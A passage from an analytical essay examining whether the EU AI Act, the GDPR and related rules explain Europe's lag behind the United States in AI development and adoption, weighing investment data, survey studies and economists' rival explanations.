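The EU conceded that keeping the original date for the high-risk rules could significantly raise costs, but it blamed late preparations, not the rules. Critics can read the Digital Omnibus as an admission that the rules were unworkable, but if the EU had believed that, it would presumably have shortened the list of high-risk uses, and it didn't. Erixon warned in 2025 that a pause would delay the Act without improving it. The Omnibus did more than delay the Act, but the teacher's tool remains high-risk.

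The other reading is that the EU gave in to lobbying. Uuk and Tamkivi had complained a year earlier that big technology companies were pressing it to weaken its AI rules. But the Omnibus gave those companies little relief from the rules on general-purpose models. It kept the main duties and gave the AI Office more power over systems built on such models. Makers of industrial machinery gained more, because the Omnibus took their products out of the main high-risk regime. Governments also pressed for a delay. Grimm mentions that Germany's digital minister asked for one. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote a report on Europe's competitiveness for the Commission, wanted the high-risk stage suspended until its drawbacks were clearer.

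The official explanation, that the preparations were late, fits the changes better than either reading, though lobbying probably explains some of the exceptions. That explanation will be much harder to believe if the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU still postpones the rules again.

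## Whether regulation explains Europe's lag in AI

Europe is far behind the United States in building AI and moderately behind in using it. A law could slow one without affecting the other, so each gap needs its own explanation.

### The gap in building AI

The model counts, company counts and investment totals below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The American and Chinese shares of computing capacity come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the European share is an estimate from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI. "Europe" includes Britain throughout.

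| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Newly funded AI companies in 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 639 |
| Share of the world's AI computing capacity | 72% | about 10% | about 5% |

One of Europe's two notable models was British, so the EU had one. The investment figure understates China's spending because it omits government funds.

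Europe does better at starting AI companies than at financing them. It had about a third as many newly funded AI companies as the United States but a fourteenth as much investment. A few giant deals account for much of the investment gap. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 was nearly twice what all of Europe's AI companies raised that year.

Europe's best-known AI developer is Mistral, in Paris. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained its new flagship in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. It previewed the model on 6 October 2026. Later that month it released the weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run the model themselves, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

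Mistral is competitive with Chinese developers in coding but well behind the best American models. By the company's own account, its Large 4 model narrowly beats the Chinese open-weight models it was compared with on two coding tests, including Terminal-Bench, where it scored 41% against 40% for GLM-5.3. That comparison left out Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the two highest scorers in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, where the top four models are all Chinese. In a blind comparison of code from Large 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, graders preferred Claude's 78% of the time.

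### The gap in using AI

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries early in 2026. It found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of Europeans. Americans spent 5.2% of all working hours using AI, about double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy.

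In 2025, 7% of American firms and 4% of EU firms used AI to produce goods or services. The share using AI for any business purpose was 20% in the EU and 17% in the United States in late 2025, but the American survey has one general question about AI use, while the European survey lists eight technologies. Bick and colleagues project that a comparable American figure would be about 34%.

A McKinsey survey in the Stanford HAI report found AI use about as common in European organisations (91%) as in North American ones (90%). But the survey counts any organisation that uses AI in at least one part of its business, which is an easy standard to meet by now.

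EU law can't explain the large differences in AI use between EU countries. More than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden use AI, compared with fewer than 10% in Poland, Greece and Romania, although the AI Act and the GDPR apply in all six countries. In Sweden, 9% of firms use AI for production, a higher share than in the United States.

Bick and colleagues also looked for the causes of the gap in AI use between American and European workers. Differences in jobs, industries, firm sizes and workers' age, sex and education account for 55% of it. Together with differences in whether employers encourage their staff to use AI, they account for nearly all of it. These are correlations, and the study did not test regulation as a cause. A company whose lawyers worry about the GDPR may well give its staff less encouragement, in which case the figure for encouragement would include some of the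 effect of regulation.

### What the AI Act can have caused so far

Europe was already behind when the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. According to data published with the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), the EU had 9% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in January 2020 and 27% as much by the end of that year. Today, Europe has about 7% as much as the United States. The estimates measure slightly different things, but the gap has probably widened since the proposal.

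Spending by American cloud companies is a more likely reason for Europe's lag in AI than the Act. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. In November 2025, Google announced $6.4 billion for cloud infrastructure in Germany and, three days later, $40 billion for data centres and other AI infrastructure in Texas. The AI Act regulates AI models and systems, so its high-risk duties don't apply to building a data centre in Frankfurt.

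Apart from its rules for general-purpose models, the Act could so far have slowed European companies mainly because they expected rules that had yet to apply. Some founders were concerned about those rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was among the European business leaders who asked the EU in July 2025 to pause the Act for two years. The EU did not pause the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules may have burdened Mistral, but they didn't stop it from training and releasing Large 4 while they were in force.

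Comparisons outside Europe also do not suggest a simple link between light rules and a strong industry. California attracted $218 billion of private AI investment in 2025, more than three-quarters of the American total, although it regulates technology more than most states do. More than half of the states received less than $100 million each. China has required companies to register public chatbots with the authorities since 2023 and restricts what the chatbots may say about politics, yet it released fifteen times as many notable models as Europe.

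### What economists found about the GDPR

The GDPR is a better test case, because it has applied since 2018.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. The study relies mainly on the timing of these changes because there was no clearly unaffected group of apps to compare with, and the apps that disappeared may have had few users.

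*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. These effects are large but cover only the first months. If some investors moved their money from Europe to the United States, the comparison also exaggerates Europe's loss, because the same money lowers the EU figures and raises the American ones.

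*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Mert Demirer and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider. EU firms cut data storage by 26% and data processing by 15% relative to similar American firms, as if the GDPR had made data 20% more expensive. Some of this reduction was intended, since the GDPR bars firms from keeping personal data they don't need. Of the three studies, this one is probably the most relevant to AI, because developers need large amounts of data and computing.

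Together the studies strongly suggest that European technology rules have done some economic harm, but they don't show that Europe would otherwise have a company like OpenAI. If the drop in venture investment was permanent and applied fully to AI, fewer and smaller deals would together have cut investment in half, so without the GDPR Europe would have raised about $42 billion in 2025 instead of $21 billion. Even $42 billion is only 15% of the American figure. The calculation leaves out start-ups that never got going in 2018 and might have become large by now, but they would have to be very large to close the rest of the gap.

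### AI products that reached Europe late

Several AI products launched in the EU months later than elsewhere, and the disputes in these cases were about laws other than the AI Act.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

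Google postponed Bard after the Irish data protection authority said it had received too little information about privacy. The same authority asked Meta to hold off training its models on Europeans' public posts, so Meta delayed its assistant. In July 2024, Meta also said it would withhold its next models for text and images from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main complaint was again about the GDPR.

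Apple's case is more debatable. Apple said the Digital Markets Act might force it to open its system to competitors in ways that would endanger users' privacy. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the delay of Apple's AI features as a sign that the company knew they would restrict competition. Apple was fighting the law at the time and had a reason to make it look harmful.

These delays inconvenienced users, and a start-up that needed one of the products may have lost significant time. But a late product does little damage to growth when a close substitute is already available, and Europeans could use ChatGPT throughout, except in Italy, where it was unavailable for about a month in 2023 over privacy concerns.

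### The rival explanations

Anu Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that Europe is behind in technology but denies that its technology rules are the reason. Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, blames four other things:

- **A fragmented market.** A company that succeeds in one EU country can't easily expand to the other 26.
- **Underdeveloped capital markets.** European companies struggle to raise enough money to grow.
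- **Harsh bankruptcy laws.** Failure costs founders more than in the United States, so fewer people take the risk.
- **Immigration policy.** The EU does too little to attract foreign talent.

The investment figures fit the point about capital well, since Europe funds many new AI companies but gives them little money. But Bradford goes too far in "severing tech regulation from its allegedly adverse effect on innovation". The GDPR studies found such an effect, though it is too small to explain the gap.

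Most of the causes Bradford lists are also matters of law. Bankruptcy rules and immigration policy are set by legislation, and differing national rules are one reason the market is fragmented. Someone who blames "regulation" in this broad sense can accept nearly all of these causes, and Cowen, who would abolish about two-thirds of all regulations, might well do so. Bradford's argument counts against the narrower claim that repealing the AI Act or the GDPR would let Europe catch up.

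Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness*, blames both kinds of law. It counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. It also describes a lack of finance for growing companies and notes that nearly 30% of the "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad. Draghi does not calculate how much of the lag each cause explains, so both sides can quote the report.

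Draghi also cites energy prices as a cause. European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters a great deal when choosing a site for a data centre. Expensive electricity may therefore explain part of the gap in computing capacity, but hardly any of the gap in adoption, since an office worker in Milan can use a chatbot running on servers elsewhere.

Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, agrees with Bradford. On the blog of his privacy training company, TeachPrivacy, he called it "magical thinking" to expect that cutting back the GDPR and the AI Act would produce an AI industry. He thinks innovation also needs foreign talent, well-funded universities and a society that values creativity. Solove has a commercial interest in privacy law, but his main point is sound. Critics of the Act can reply that deregulation might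 be necessary without being sufficient. Solove also claims, without offering evidence, that deregulation would reduce innovation in safe and privacy-friendly products.

Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist, is gloomier than any of them. In *Thriving in Today's Age of Abundance* (2026), he expects the EU to be one of AI's biggest losers. He mentions energy policy and fragmented capital markets before high taxes and an "ever-expanding regulatory state". He sees some advantages for Europe if AI creates great wealth. Europeans already work less and value leisure more, and their tax and welfare systems would make it easier to share the gains if machines did more of the work. But he thinks a major crisis is likely to come first.

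### Does Europe need frontier models of its own?

Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo, in *The smart second mover*, want Europe to admit that it has lost the race to build the best models and to concentrate on using them. They compare its position to that of Germany and the United States in the nineteenth century, which prospered by using technology that Britain had invented. If competition keeps making AI cheaper, they argue, most of the profit may go to the firms that apply it best, and Europe has strong carmakers, drug companies and machine builders.

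Their plan includes a lot of deregulation, including removing the AI Act's high-risk rules and loosening the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions. They describe Annex III as covering manufacturing and health care, but the rules most relevant to factories are those for AI inside regulated products. The Digital Omnibus has since eased those rules for industrial machinery.

The plan also includes new regulation. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want the EU to make AI developers use open standards, so that customers can switch easily between models. They worry that European industry could otherwise end up like Europe's hotels, which pay fees of up to 30% to a booking platform.

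This strategy depends on foreign companies being able to sell to Europe. In June 2026, a US order cut foreign users off from one of Anthropic's models. A European company that had built a product on that model would have needed a replacement, however good it was at adopting AI. Open standards would help it switch, but not much if an order covered every leading American model.

Europe 2031 argues that other governments would be less likely to restrict Europe's access if Europe owned more of the world's computing capacity. It calls for raising Europe's share from 5% to 15% by 2031. Open-weight models are a cheaper safeguard, because nobody can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. Large 4 is therefore useful as a backup even though Claude writes better code. For most firms, a backup somewhat worse than the best American model would be enough. That is less true in fields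 such as cyber defence, where an attacker might have the better model.

### Cowen's predictions so far

Cowen made his predictions about Europe in January 2025, so there are less than two years of evidence.

The prediction of no economic upturn has held up so far. In spring 2026, Rogoff called European growth "glacial" and said that Germany had effectively stalled. But it was a safe prediction, since output per hour rose by 29% in the euro area between 1995 and 2025, compared with 85% in the United States. Germany has yet to justify Cowen's confidence that it responds well in a crisis.

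Europe is free-riding on AI technology built mostly elsewhere, but Europeans get less out of it than Americans do. Bick and colleagues estimate that AI saves 1.4% of working hours in the six European countries they surveyed, about 60% of the 2.3% it saves in the United States. The Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden, the countries Cowen was most optimistic about, are among Europe's leading adopters. The June 2026 order shows that Europe's access to foreign technology can be interrupted.

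The same survey allows a rough check of Cowen's figure of half a percentage point of extra growth a year. In the United States, AI saves 2.3% of working hours. Spread over the little more than three years since ChatGPT's release, that comes to about 0.7 points a year if workers turned all the time they saved into extra output. They probably didn't, which would bring the figure closer to Cowen's. The European equivalent is about 0.4 points. Both estimates rely on workers' own reports of the time they saved and leave out anything AI does without a worker involved.

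**Comfortable stagnation.** It is too early to judge a forecast for around 2050. Before then, Cowen expects Europe to be okay, while Rogoff expects a major crisis. A debt crisis in France or Italy would support Rogoff's view, whatever happened to the AI Act.
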